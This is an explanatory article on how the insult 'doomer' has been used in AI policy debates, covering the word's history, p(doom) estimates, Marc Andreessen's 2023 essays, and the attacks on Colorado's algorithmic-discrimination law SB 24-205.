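# How the word "doomer" has been used against AI regulation that has nothing to do with catastrophe

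## What "doomer" means and how to tell whether its use has widened

"Doomer" is an informal and usually unfriendly name for someone who expects disaster. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), it mostly means a person who thinks advanced AI is fairly likely to cause human extinction or something about as bad. Many people who want AI regulated don't think this. Some object to software that marks down job applicants by race, for example, and others want companies to disclose what data went into a model. The word's use has widened if opponents of regulation have come to call these people doomers too.

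Whether the word's use has widened matters because calling someone a "doomer" implies that they overrate the odds of the end of the world. That objection is relevant to someone who predicts extinction, whether or not it is right, but not to someone who says that a hiring program discriminates against women.

### From peak oil to AI

The noun "doomer" is centuries old. According to Merriam-Webster's entry for the word, it once meant a person who pronounces a legal sentence, such as a judge, because "doom" in early English meant a law or a judgment. It could also mean someone who predicted bad outcomes.

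The modern sense developed on internet forums in the 2000s, among people worried about peak oil, the moment when world oil production stops growing and starts to fall. Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), an essay signed "Doctor Doom", is an early example. The writer had come across Matt Savinar's website LifeAfterTheOilCrash, which argued that it was too late for the world to switch to other energy and that billions would starve or die in wars over what remained. "I became a doomer," the writer says. Further reading turned up flaws in the argument, such as the assumption that a single source of energy would have to replace oil, when several together might. By the end, the essay calls doomerism a "dogma" and likens it to a doomsday cult, so it uses the word both as a confession and as an insult. The writer also complains that doomers stretched the label "optimist" to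 cover anybody who did not think collapse and mass death inevitable.

*Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) quotes an early 2009 Toronto Star feature that counted Savinar among "the high priests of the doomer set". People next applied the word to climate. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan began drawing "the Doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. Two years later the climate magazine Grist (2020) included "doomer" in its words of the year, meaning a person so convinced of all-out collapse that trying to prevent it seems pointless.

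In most of these cases, giving up is a large part of the meaning. Merriam-Webster, in an entry last updated in July 2025, defines a doomer as "an extreme pessimist", mentions AI and the climate as typical subjects, and adds that doomers often believe nothing can be done. But AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer from a group that works to make advanced AI beneficial, notes that few people are such fatalists about AI. Most of those who give the worst odds still think prevention is worth trying. A person who lobbies for a bill presumably believes it might help, so the typical target of the insult in a fight over AI legislation has not given up.

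The word took hold in AI in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and researchers and executives signed open letters about extinction. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that "AI Doomerism" was going mainstream and blamed the mass media. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the word the same year in an essay against AI's critics.

### How much doom makes a doomer

By then, people who worried about AI catastrophe had their own shorthand, "p(doom)", for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. It borrows the notation of probability theory, where p(X) is the chance that X happens. For years the term was half a joke among researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recounts how it reached the wider public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that accused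 the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives and drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

Axios also lists estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk, who has gone as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates cover different outcomes, since Hubinger's is for extinction by a deadline and Amodei's is for anything that counts as really bad. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects on more tactical grounds that opponents dismiss the figure as made up, and that explaining probability to them tends not to help.

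There is no agreed probability of AI catastrophe above which a person counts as a doomer. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, collected estimates from people who took the risk seriously. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said 2% and the philosopher William MacAskill 3%. People working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, said about 30% on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in the field, seemed to be above 90%. If "doomer" applies to all of them, it includes people who think humanity will very probably be fine.

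AISafety.info distinguishes three beliefs that might get someone called a doomer. The first is that extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, a common view among AI researchers and even the heads of AI companies. The second is that extinction is highly probable, which is Yudkowsky's position. The third, that extinction is certain and trying to prevent it is a waste of time, is rare. The explainer also reports odder uses of the word, for the fear that AI will put artists out of work and for the opinion that AI will never be much good, which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning. People already used the word loosely, so one strange use in a political argument doesn't have to be the result of a campaign.

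Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, proposed replacing the word with labels based on how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. Someone below about 2% would be an "AGI risk fractionalist" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). Someone from 2% to 20% would be "AGI-wary", from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and above that "AGI-grim". On this scale MacAskill is wary, the average alignment worker is alarmed, and Yudkowsky is grim. According to AISafety.info, no replacement has caught on.

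In the narrow sense, a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI is fairly likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This definition is rough, but no sharper one is available. In the wide sense, a doomer is anyone who favours AI rules or voices worry about AI, whatever they think about extinction.

### Why people object to the word

Some people happily call themselves doomers. One is Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk and puts the chance that AI kills everyone in our lifetimes at about half. But the word more often comes from critics, who rarely mean it kindly.

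People in the AI safety community complain that "doomer" is rude and, more importantly, that it turns an estimate into an identity. Someone who puts the odds of catastrophe at 30% today can say 10% next year without embarrassment if the evidence improves. That is harder for someone known as a doomer, who has a side and friends on it. The word is also ambiguous. One member of the community had always taken it to mean someone who puts the odds at 80% or more, but got several different definitions when asking around at a party.

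The objection most relevant to regulation, from AISafety.info, is that "doomer" conflates how likely a person thinks extinction is with what that person wants done about AI. Someone can put extinction at one in a thousand and still want strict rules on facial recognition, or put it at one in three and think a particular bill is useless. The label also suggests hostility to technology in general, but many people called doomers are keen on technology and make an exception for AI.

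The use of "doomer" is partly defensible. Opponents will name a movement that spends heavily on political advocacy, and this one has not settled on a name for itself. "AI safety" now covers people with quite different worries, and Yudkowsky's preferred "AI notkilleveryoneism" is too long for a headline. But these points defend only the narrow sense of the word, and they give no reason to call a supporter of hiring audits a doomer.

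### The rules in question

The rules at issue are mostly dull by comparison with extinction.

- Bans on algorithmic discrimination forbid unlawful unequal treatment, or unequal effects, by race, sex or another protected trait, when an automated decision produces them.
- Transparency rules require a company to disclose something about an AI system, its training data, its safety practices or its output.
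- Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law, and the fight over it concerns whether American states may have AI laws of their own, including a proposed moratorium that would stop them enforcing such laws for a fixed number of years.
- The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and it includes duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can do many kinds of task.
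- Measures on jobs and data centres deal with layoffs, electricity bills, water and land.

Some of these do concern catastrophe. Legislators may require safety practices to be published because they fear a disaster, so whether "doomer" is out of place for a transparency rule depends on what the rule contains.

There is also a group of people who make the question easier to test. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter post about a magazine article on AI pessimists, describes a separate camp that usually goes by the name "AI ethics". Its members want regulation too. They also tend to think that people exaggerate the speed of AI progress, and many have written off AGI as science fiction or a scam. If someone calls a member of that camp a doomer for supporting a law, the narrow sense cannot explain it. (How many ordinary supporters of AI rules expect extinction is a matter for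 opinion polls.)

### Sorting a use

Take any recorded use of the word and write down who spoke, when, which person or rule the speaker meant, whether the speaker or a journalist chose the word, and what the target has said about extinction, if anything. Then put it in one of four bins:

- Narrow sense: the speaker means someone who thinks extinction or a comparable catastrophe is fairly likely.
- Wide sense: the speaker means someone who favours AI rules or worries about AI, whatever that person thinks about extinction.
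- Substitute label: the speaker picks another dismissive word where "doomer" might have gone, such as "woke", "European-style", "Luddite" or "decel" (from "decelerate", for someone who wants to slow technology down).
- Reporter's use: the journalist or headline writer supplies "doomer", and the person quoted does not.

Alexander's post of 13 March 2023 is a clear case of narrow use. Alexander chose the word himself and put it in the title. He applies it to himself, up to a point, and to "some people" who are gloomier, with Yudkowsky at the far end. The post lists the targets' views on extinction as percentages, and no law is involved. The use is also friendly, which shows that whether a use is narrow and whether it is an insult are separate questions.

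The Techdirt piece is harder to classify. It criticizes a New York Times essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin titled "If we don't master AI, it will master us". Techdirt chose the word "doomer", and the three essayists may or may not have a p(doom). But their title is about humans losing control, which is one of the catastrophes the narrow sense covers, so this use also counts as narrow, though with less confidence.

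Merriam-Webster gives an example that is harder to classify, from Benj Edwards of Ars Technica in January 2025. Edwards wrote that the California legislator Scott Wiener had proposed an AI bill with prominent backers whom critics called "AI doomers", and explained the phrase as meaning people who feared the uncontrolled progress of machine intelligence. He reported that the label was applied to supporters of a regulation but named no critic in that passage, so it counts as a reporter's use until someone finds a critic saying it. His explanation also uses the narrow meaning of the term.

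The clearest evidence that the word's use has widened would be a named speaker calling someone a doomer for backing, say, a hiring-bias law, when that person has dismissed the risk of extinction or has never shown any sign of expecting it. If the person does fear extinction, the case proves little, because the word would fit them whatever bill they supported. Silence is weaker evidence than a denial, since someone who has never mentioned extinction may still fear it. When a speaker applies the word to a bill instead of a person, the evidence depends on what the bill regulates. Calling a bill "woke" shows contempt for it but isn't evidence of what "doomer" means.

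### How far a word can widen

*Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (Sartori 1970) distinguishes two ways of widening a term. Sartori, a political scientist, was worried about scholars who took terms devised for Western governments and applied them to the whole world. He used a distinction from logic between a word's extension, the set of things it applies to, and its intension, the set of properties a thing must have for the word to apply. One can widen a term honestly by dropping a property. "Civil service" becomes "administration" and then "staff". Each term covers more societies because it requires fewer properties, and each is still reasonably exact. Sartori called the dishonest or careless version conceptual stretching, in which the extension grows while the intension becomes vague.

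A speaker who announced that "doomer" meant anybody who wants AI rules would be making Sartori's honest move, widening the word by dropping the expectation of catastrophe from its definition. That definition would be ugly but clear. The word misleads when a speaker applies it to the backer of a disclosure law and the audience still takes it to mean someone who thinks robots will kill us all, because it then covers more people while still implying that they expect catastrophe.

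Sartori also warned about words with no opposite. Political theorists of the time explained everything through "groups" and never said what was not a group, so the term applied to everything and could not be used to classify anything. That suggests checking whether a heavy user of "doomer" would decline to apply it to any supporter of AI regulation.

In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that concepts such as trauma, bullying and prejudice had spread "vertically", to milder cases of the same thing, and "horizontally", to new kinds of thing. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) uses bullying as an example. In the 1970s the word meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to acts that were not repeated or not intended.

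Vertical creep would extend "doomer" from people like Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, to people who put it at 5%. The word plainly has this wider use, and may have had it from the start, but that doesn't bear on rules about biased software. Horizontal creep would extend the word from people worried about extinction to people worried about discrimination, disclosure or electricity bills. Only horizontal creep would show that the word has spread to debates over ordinary rules. The two are easy to confuse because both apply an extreme label to someone fairly moderate.

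Haslam's explanation fits "doomer" less well. It concerns concepts of harm and attributes their widening mainly to people becoming more sensitive to harm. "Doomer" is a word for people who warn of harm, often used by others who think the warning is overdone, so any pressure to widen it probably comes from somewhere else. The method is still worth borrowing. Haslam and colleagues describe a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which the meaning of "addiction" shifted from substances towards things like gaming. They also describe research that pooled studies diagnosing the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual. It found no general loosening of diagnosis, though some disorders had clearly expanded. Critics had long said that diagnosis was loosening across the board, so a common belief that a category has widened is weak evidence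 that it has.

The claim that "doomer" has widened can also be weaker or stronger. The weakest claim is occasional wide use, meaning a few cases, perhaps all from one person, in which the word is applied to someone who never mentioned extinction. A stronger claim is habitual wide use, which requires several independent speakers who regularly use the word that way. Independence is hard to establish, because five officials repeating one memo count as a single speaker, and so does one person with fifty posts. The strongest claim is replacement, meaning that the old meaning has disappeared and anyone who wanted to talk about people who expect extinction would have to find another word.

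It already looks unlikely that a wider meaning of "doomer" has replaced the one about catastrophe. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by Internet of Bugs, divides the public argument about AI into accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and skeptics. It sides with the skeptics, who complain about harm that AI does now, such as faulty facial recognition, fake sexual images of real people and court cases invented by a chatbot. A wider "doomer" would include these skeptics, but the piece uses the word for a different group. In September 2026, Axios still called "doom" a catch-all for engineered weapons, crippling cyberattacks and machines beyond anyone's control. The same article treated jobs, power bills and data centres as a separate grievance, which Americans had before most of them had heard of p(doom).

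## Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay and its several kinds of doomer

Marc Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups. On 6 June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen 2023), an essay of almost 7,000 words, on the firm's website. It mainly argues that AI will improve nearly everything, from tutoring to war. The essay is a useful early example of how "doomer" has been applied to people with quite different worries. It uses the word seven times, and "doomerism" once.

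### Five risks, three kinds of doomer

Andreessen sorts fears about AI into five risks. He rejects four of them and accepts the last.

| The fear | Does he call these people doomers? | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI will kill us all | Yes: "the first and original AI doomer risk" | AI is code and has no goals of its own |
| AI will ruin our society | Yes: "this kind of doomer" | Limits on what AI may say lead to censorship |
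| AI will take all our jobs | Yes: "automation-kills-jobs doomers" | New technology has always led to more jobs at higher wages |
| AI will cause crippling inequality | No | Sellers want the biggest possible market, so everyone gets the technology |
| Bad people will do bad things with AI | No | True, but existing laws cover it and AI helps with defence |

The first row uses "doomer" in the narrow sense, and Andreessen calls AI risk an apocalypse cult. In the second row, he extends the word to people who fear that AI's output will do profound damage to humanity "even if we're not literally killed". By damage he means hate speech, misinformation and "algorithmic bias", which he treats as the mathematical counterpart of hate speech. He therefore explicitly removes extinction from the definition. In Sartori's terms this is the honest way to widen a label, because the passage makes clear that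 these doomers don't expect to die.

Andreessen still keeps the idea of ruin. A person can want an employer to audit its hiring program without believing that society will otherwise fall apart, and "doomer" fits that person only because Andreessen has described the person's worry as a prediction of disaster.

His reply to the second fear is also entirely about speech. He draws on the fights over social media moderation, where he thinks modest limits on terrible content grew into broad censorship, and he warns against letting the "thought police" suppress AI. But a rule against biased hiring software restricts decisions about job applicants, not what a chatbot may say. His argument that does bear on such a rule comes under the fifth risk, where he says every proposed bad use of AI he knows of is already illegal. This is a respectable argument against a new discrimination law, because American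 employers already could not lawfully reject people by race, and it does not depend on his claims about doomers.

Andreessen uses the word most broadly in a passage about motives. He writes that there is a whole profession of "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist" and "AI risk researcher", and that its members "are paid to be doomers". This includes people in AI ethics, many of whom reject the forecast of catastrophe that the word usually implies. But he doesn't name any ethicist or tie the insult to a particular law.

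At least one reader understood "doomer" in the essay's wide sense. A Fortune article published the next day, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023), listed worry about hate speech and misinformation among the "doomer" myths that the essay attacked.

### Baptists and Bootleggers

The essay's case against regulation rests on an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists in the United States campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, did better business when the legal shops had to close. Both groups wanted the same law, and a politician could help the bootleggers while giving the Baptists' moral reasons for it.

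Andreessen moves the story to Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI in five steps:

1. The Baptists of AI sincerely believe that it presents an existential risk.
2. The Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money behind regulatory barriers, in a government-blessed cartel safe from start-ups and open-source software (software whose code anyone may use and change).
3. Some apparent Baptists are really Bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets pay them to attack AI.
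4. The Bootleggers win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, the big banks co-opted it, and the same banks are now much larger.
5. So even when the Baptists are right, they provide cover for the Bootleggers, and this is happening "in the drive for AI regulation right now".

Steps 1 to 3 are about motives, but the argument depends on step 4, which is about outcomes. If the self-interested side always ends up shaping the law, it no longer matters what a proposed rule says or whether the problem is real. By step 5 the target has grown from people who fear extinction to AI regulation in general.

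Someone who campaigns against biased hiring software has no obvious place in this scheme. They aren't a Baptist, because Andreessen defines Baptists by concern about existential risk, and they aren't a chief executive, so they could fit only as a paid critic, under step 3. His links for that step suggest that it takes little to count as one. One goes to a Brookings Institution post on why the US government should regulate AI. Another goes to Stanford. The writer Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, followed that link and found researchers who already worked there reporting many benefits of AI and some causes for concern. Jacobs calls it "a plain old lie" to describe them as "paid to attack AI".

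The essay still contains a good argument. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a firm of ten people as for a firm of ten thousand. Legislators also depend on large companies to explain how the technology works, so they will tend to write rules that large companies can accept. A sincere campaigner, an honest official and a chief executive acting for shareholders could together produce a law that keeps out competitors and protects hardly anybody.

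Andreessen made roughly this argument in a podcast that summer, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023). He said a company would need fleets of lawyers, policy staff and compliance checklists to be in the AI business, and that the lobbying was aimed at open-source developers as well as start-ups. He could point to the technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had testified before Congress in May 2023. Many of them went on to ask for regulation, which companies don't usually do. But when Confino asked which "big companies" Andreessen meant, an a16z spokesperson declined to give examples.

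A rule isn't necessarily bad because some of its supporters profit from it. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from laws that require them, and the alarms still warn people about fires. Whether a rule is bad depends on the burdens it imposes and what it achieves. Knowing who gains is a reason to examine both more closely, and perhaps to be suspicious of particular clauses, but it isn't enough to judge the rule.

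The banks grew after Dodd-Frank passed, but that doesn't show that the law made them grow. And a single law, even a very bad one, is weak evidence that Bootleggers generally win.

The argument also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups and who sat on the board of Meta. He stands to gain if the rules fail. Jacobs makes this complaint heatedly, noting that Andreessen questions everybody's motives but his own. If a financial interest disqualifies an argument, it disqualifies Andreessen's, Altman's and those of most other people who discuss AI. Andreessen partly accepts this. He writes that questioning people's motives isn't enough and promises to address their arguments on the merits, but a few paragraphs later he calls the AI risk movement a cult.

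The concern that regulation would create a cartel still has to be considered separately for each rule. Requiring a licence to build any large model would suit incumbents very well. It is hard to see how a ban on rejecting applicants because of their race would create a cartel, although adding an expensive yearly audit to the ban might.

### Did worry about bias branch off from worry about extinction?

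Andreessen has a historical reason for using one word for both. He writes that concern about social harm is relatively recent and "branched off from and somewhat took over" the AI risk movement. If that were true, it would be fair enough to use "doomer" for both branches.

He cites a change of vocabulary as evidence. He says that people who feared AI would kill everyone spoke of "AI safety", and that people worried about societal harms replaced this with "AI alignment". This is wrong, because "alignment" was the extinction camp's own word, and Scott Alexander's post had used it that way three months before the essay.

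Research on bias has its own history, which is longer than Andreessen allows. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems" in 1996, four years before Yudkowsky co-founded his research institute. Their examples included airline reservation software that favoured some carriers' flights. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict who would reoffend, and found that it wrongly marked black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. This work came out of computer ethics, civil rights and journalism, not fears of extinction.

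A few paragraphs later, Andreessen gives a second account of where these worries came from. He says the worries about hate speech, algorithmic bias and misinformation are "being directly transferred" from the social media wars. That sounds about right for misinformation. But a concern that came from social media did not branch off from a concern about killer AI, as his first account has it, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Jacobs doubts even the social media account. He isn't sure that the people worried about AI are the same people who wanted speech codes, and he remarks that Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke".

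Andreessen is right that people who feared extinction complained that others had taken over their vocabulary, which led to the proposal to say "AI notkilleveryoneism". But a dispute over a name doesn't show that one group descended from the other.

### The manifesto and the decels

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen (2023) widened the attack and dropped the word "doomer". The word "decel" does not appear either. He declares "We have enemies", explains that these are bad ideas and not bad people, and claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for sixty years under names including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and "sustainability".

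Like the June essay, the list groups extinction with ethics, which suggests that Andreessen sees his opponents as one group whichever insult he uses. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said he had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation but had spoiled it with "a literal enemies list". Fortune (2023) said both essays were largely about bashing his ideological opponents.

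The manifesto's own term of abuse is "deceleration". Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". 404 Media restated this in its headline as a claim that AI regulation is a form of murder. He didn't write that, though the inference has some basis. A rule that delayed a medical product by two years would clearly be deceleration, but a rule requiring employers to tell applicants when software has screened them would cause very little.

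This language comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022. Andreessen lists that account first among the manifesto's "patron saints". People in the movement call their opponents "decels" as well as doomers.

The difference between the two insults matters for regulation because "doomer" is about what someone expects to happen, while "decel" is mostly about what someone wants done. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines a decel as someone who thinks that AI and other new technologies are developing fast enough to cause very serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow them down. In its milder example, from a November 2023 TechCrunch article, decels still want to build new AI and "just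 want to be more careful about it". Studio Dirt's piece on e/acc's many labels distinguishes decels from doomers in the narrow sense, and also lists "safetycels", people who want safety first.

Critics of regulation had the word "decel" for people who want to go slower, so they didn't need "doomer" for that. But "decel" is a poor fit for someone who wants a hiring program tested for bias and has no opinion on how fast AI should develop. People also use the word more loosely now. The 404 Media headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies it to Donald Trump.

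### What the dates settle

In June 2023, Andreessen was calling people who worried about algorithmic bias doomers. The word therefore had this wide sense before 2024, when Colorado passed its law on algorithmic discrimination and the European Union adopted the AI Act.

The order of events is less clear for the European law, because the European Parliament approved a draft in the same month the essay was published. A few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen said he had written the essay partly because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels. He may well have had the draft in mind, though the essay doesn't mention it.

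The dates don't show that Andreessen coined the wide sense of "doomer" or that anyone got it from him. Someone who called a disclosure bill a doomer project in 2025 might have read the essay or picked up the word online. On its own, the essay is evidence only of occasional wide use.

Andreessen did not stick to the wide sense either. In the Stratechery interview, within weeks of the essay, he used "doomers" in the narrow sense, for people who think that AI will behave as if it had come through four billion years of violent evolution. He named the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as their founding text. Neither he nor his interviewer remarked on the difference.

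## Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law and the words used against it

Andreessen's 2023 essay treated worry about "algorithmic bias" as a kind of doomerism. Eleven months later Colorado passed a law on that subject, Senate Bill 24-205, and opponents spent the next two years attacking it. If "doomer" had become an ordinary name for people who want AI rules, some of those opponents should have used it.

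Sponsors introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, and both chambers had passed it by 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The House vote was 41 to 22 and the final Senate vote 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May and, in a letter, asked legislators to change it before February 2026, when its main duties were to begin.

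### What the law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", and its protected traits include age, disability and religion as well as race and sex. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about someone's education, job, loan, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on how powerful it is, so even a small program that scores would-be tenants would qualify.

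Suppose a Denver company with 400 employees buys a program that scores job applications. The program's maker is the "developer" and the company is the "deployer". Under SB 24-205 they would have had to do roughly the following:

1. The developer takes reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination in the uses it intends and contracts for. It tells the employer what sort of data it trained the program on, what the program's limits are and how it tested for bias.
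2. The employer adopts a risk-management policy and completes an impact assessment, which it repeats at least once a year.
3. The employer tells applicants, before deciding, that software will play a substantial part in the decision.
4. If it rejects someone, it explains the main reasons and how the software contributed. The applicant gets a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, to a human being where that is technically feasible.
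5. If either company discovers that the program has discriminated, it informs the state's attorney general within 90 days.

A company that met its duties under the law was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Employers with fewer than 50 staff that met certain conditions could skip the policy and the assessment, but they still had to notify applicants.

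The word "impact" in the definition brings in disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group more than others. SB 24-205 sets no numerical test for disparate impact. In hiring, the usual starting point is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines that compares the rates at which different groups pass a selection test.

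Say 300 men and 200 women apply, and the program passes 150 of the men and 70 of the women. The women's pass rate is 35% and the men's is 50%, a ratio of 0.7. That is below four-fifths (0.8), so the result is a warning sign. If the program passed men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. With a tenth as many applicants, the ratio would still be 0.7, but chance could easily explain the gap.

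Even a large and reliable gap between groups doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law, because federal employment law lets an employer defend a test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Suppose the program marks people down for breaks in their work history, and more women than men have taken time off to raise children. The employer should stop counting those breaks if they don't predict how well someone will do the job, but whether to count them is debatable if they do.

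### Does it deal with catastrophe?

The risks that SB 24-205 requires companies to manage are risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the law never mentions extinction, loss of control over AI or mass casualties. It exempts most research and testing before release and most work under contract to the Department of Defense, which would be very strange exemptions in a law about dangerous AI. A "safety clause" at the end refers to the public peace, health and safety, but this is stock wording that Colorado legislators add to bills they want to take effect at once.

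People in Colorado recognized at the time that SB 24-205 was not about catastrophe. A column in Colorado Lawyer (2024), the state bar association's magazine, used the law to illustrate a rift among people who worry about AI. It grouped the law with the "AI Ethics" camp and contrasted it with a California bill aimed at "mass casualties", which that state's governor did not sign. In a speech published by the Colorado Attorney General (2024), Attorney General Phil Weiser called SB 24-205 the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Law".

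Anyone who called this a doomer law would have been using the word in the wide sense.

### "Woke AI"

Opponents instead used the insult "woke", once slang for being alert to racial injustice and now mostly a term of abuse for left-wing politics about race and sex. It often appears with "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), the usual name for programmes that try to bring more people from under-represented groups into companies and universities.

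The most prominent critic was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he told the *All-In* podcast in autumn 2025 that the only way he could see for developers to comply was to build "a new DEI layer" into their models to prevent outputs with a disparate impact on protected groups. "So, we're back to woke AI again," he said, and he called this the whole point of the Colorado law. The phrase was already familiar from an order Trump had signed in July, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

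Sacks repeated the charge on television that December, objecting to Democratic states "trying to insert their woke ideology in AI models", according to Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. Around the same time, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law and Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that Colorado would in effect require "a DEI oversight layer" on all algorithmic systems. Their phrase is so close to the one Sacks had used that it is hard to treat the two as independent.

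Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado over SB 24-205 on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls the law "decidedly not an anti-discrimination law" and an attempt to impose "State-enforced orthodoxy". xAI said the law would push developers towards "progressive ideology instead of the truth". The federal government joined the case two weeks later. In blunter terms, Harmeet Dhillon, who ran the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, condemned laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" and spoke of a "radical, far left worldview" (Justice Department, 2026).

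Sacks also used "European-style" on the podcast, but he had been talking about California's safety-disclosure law and the prospect of 50 states each requiring its own reports by its own deadlines, so his complaint was more about state rules in general than about Colorado's.

Democrats who had doubts about the law used much milder language. In his signing letter, which xAI quotes in its complaint, Polis expressed "reservations" and worried that the law might hurt an industry behind much of the state's technological progress. Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. Shannon Bird, a Democratic state legislator who opposed the bill, said it went too far and would stifle innovation, according to Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026). The conservative site Complete Colorado also used mild language, calling it a "flawed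 bill" in *Senate Bill 205* (2025).

### The missing "doomer"

There is no documented case of anyone using "doomer" against SB 24-205 or its sponsors. Someone may have done so in a post on X or on a podcast, where such remarks are easy to miss, but the prominent attacks described above did not include the word.

Some opponents accused supporters of AI rules of exaggerated fear. On Fox Business, Sacks said that "horror stories" without data behind them were shaping state AI bills, which he called a "knee-jerk reaction". Frazier and Thierer wrote that Democrats wanted to turn AI into a "boogeyman" and risked leaving the country in a technological Stone Age. They didn't use the word "doomer", but they made much the same accusation about state AI bills in general, including Colorado's.

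Manny Rutinel, one of the bill's two main House sponsors, was probably the sponsor most exposed to the label "doomer." He ran for Congress in 2026. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that he has ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement some of whose donors fund work on catastrophic AI risk. He also sponsored a bill to protect whistleblowers at the companies building the most advanced AI. An opponent who called him a doomer might therefore mean it in the narrow sense, though one can't tell from his ties what he thinks about extinction. If an opponent used the word against Senator Robert Rodriguez, who introduced SB 24-205 and led the work on it, that would be clearer evidence of a broader use, but no example has surfaced.

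Opponents of Colorado's law have used "woke" instead of "doomer". Calling people woke accuses them of wanting to impose their politics on everyone else, not of making a bad forecast. The charge is also easier to attach to a law about race and sex, so opponents had little need for "doomer".

The audience probably mattered too. On the podcast, Sacks was explaining why too few Republicans had backed a federal ban on state AI laws. He predicted that more would "come on board" once they saw what Democratic states were doing. A warning about DEI in chatbots would presumably persuade them more than a complaint about people who fear extinction, because some Republican voters share that fear.

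### The argument behind the insult

The critics also had a substantive case, and much of it has nothing to do with wokeness.

The first objection was cost. Frazier and Thierer cite an analysis that forecast more than 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output in the technology sector alone. Nobody can test this forecast, because the law never took effect. The worry is reasonable, since developers of any size would have needed the documentation and the small-business exemption covered only deployers. Fortune (2024) quoted Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of a start-up called Thumper.ai, who thought it was too soon to fix definitions when AI was still in "primordial soup". He and the other critics in that article agreed that algorithmic discrimination was a serious problem, but they wanted to strengthen existing anti-discrimination laws instead.

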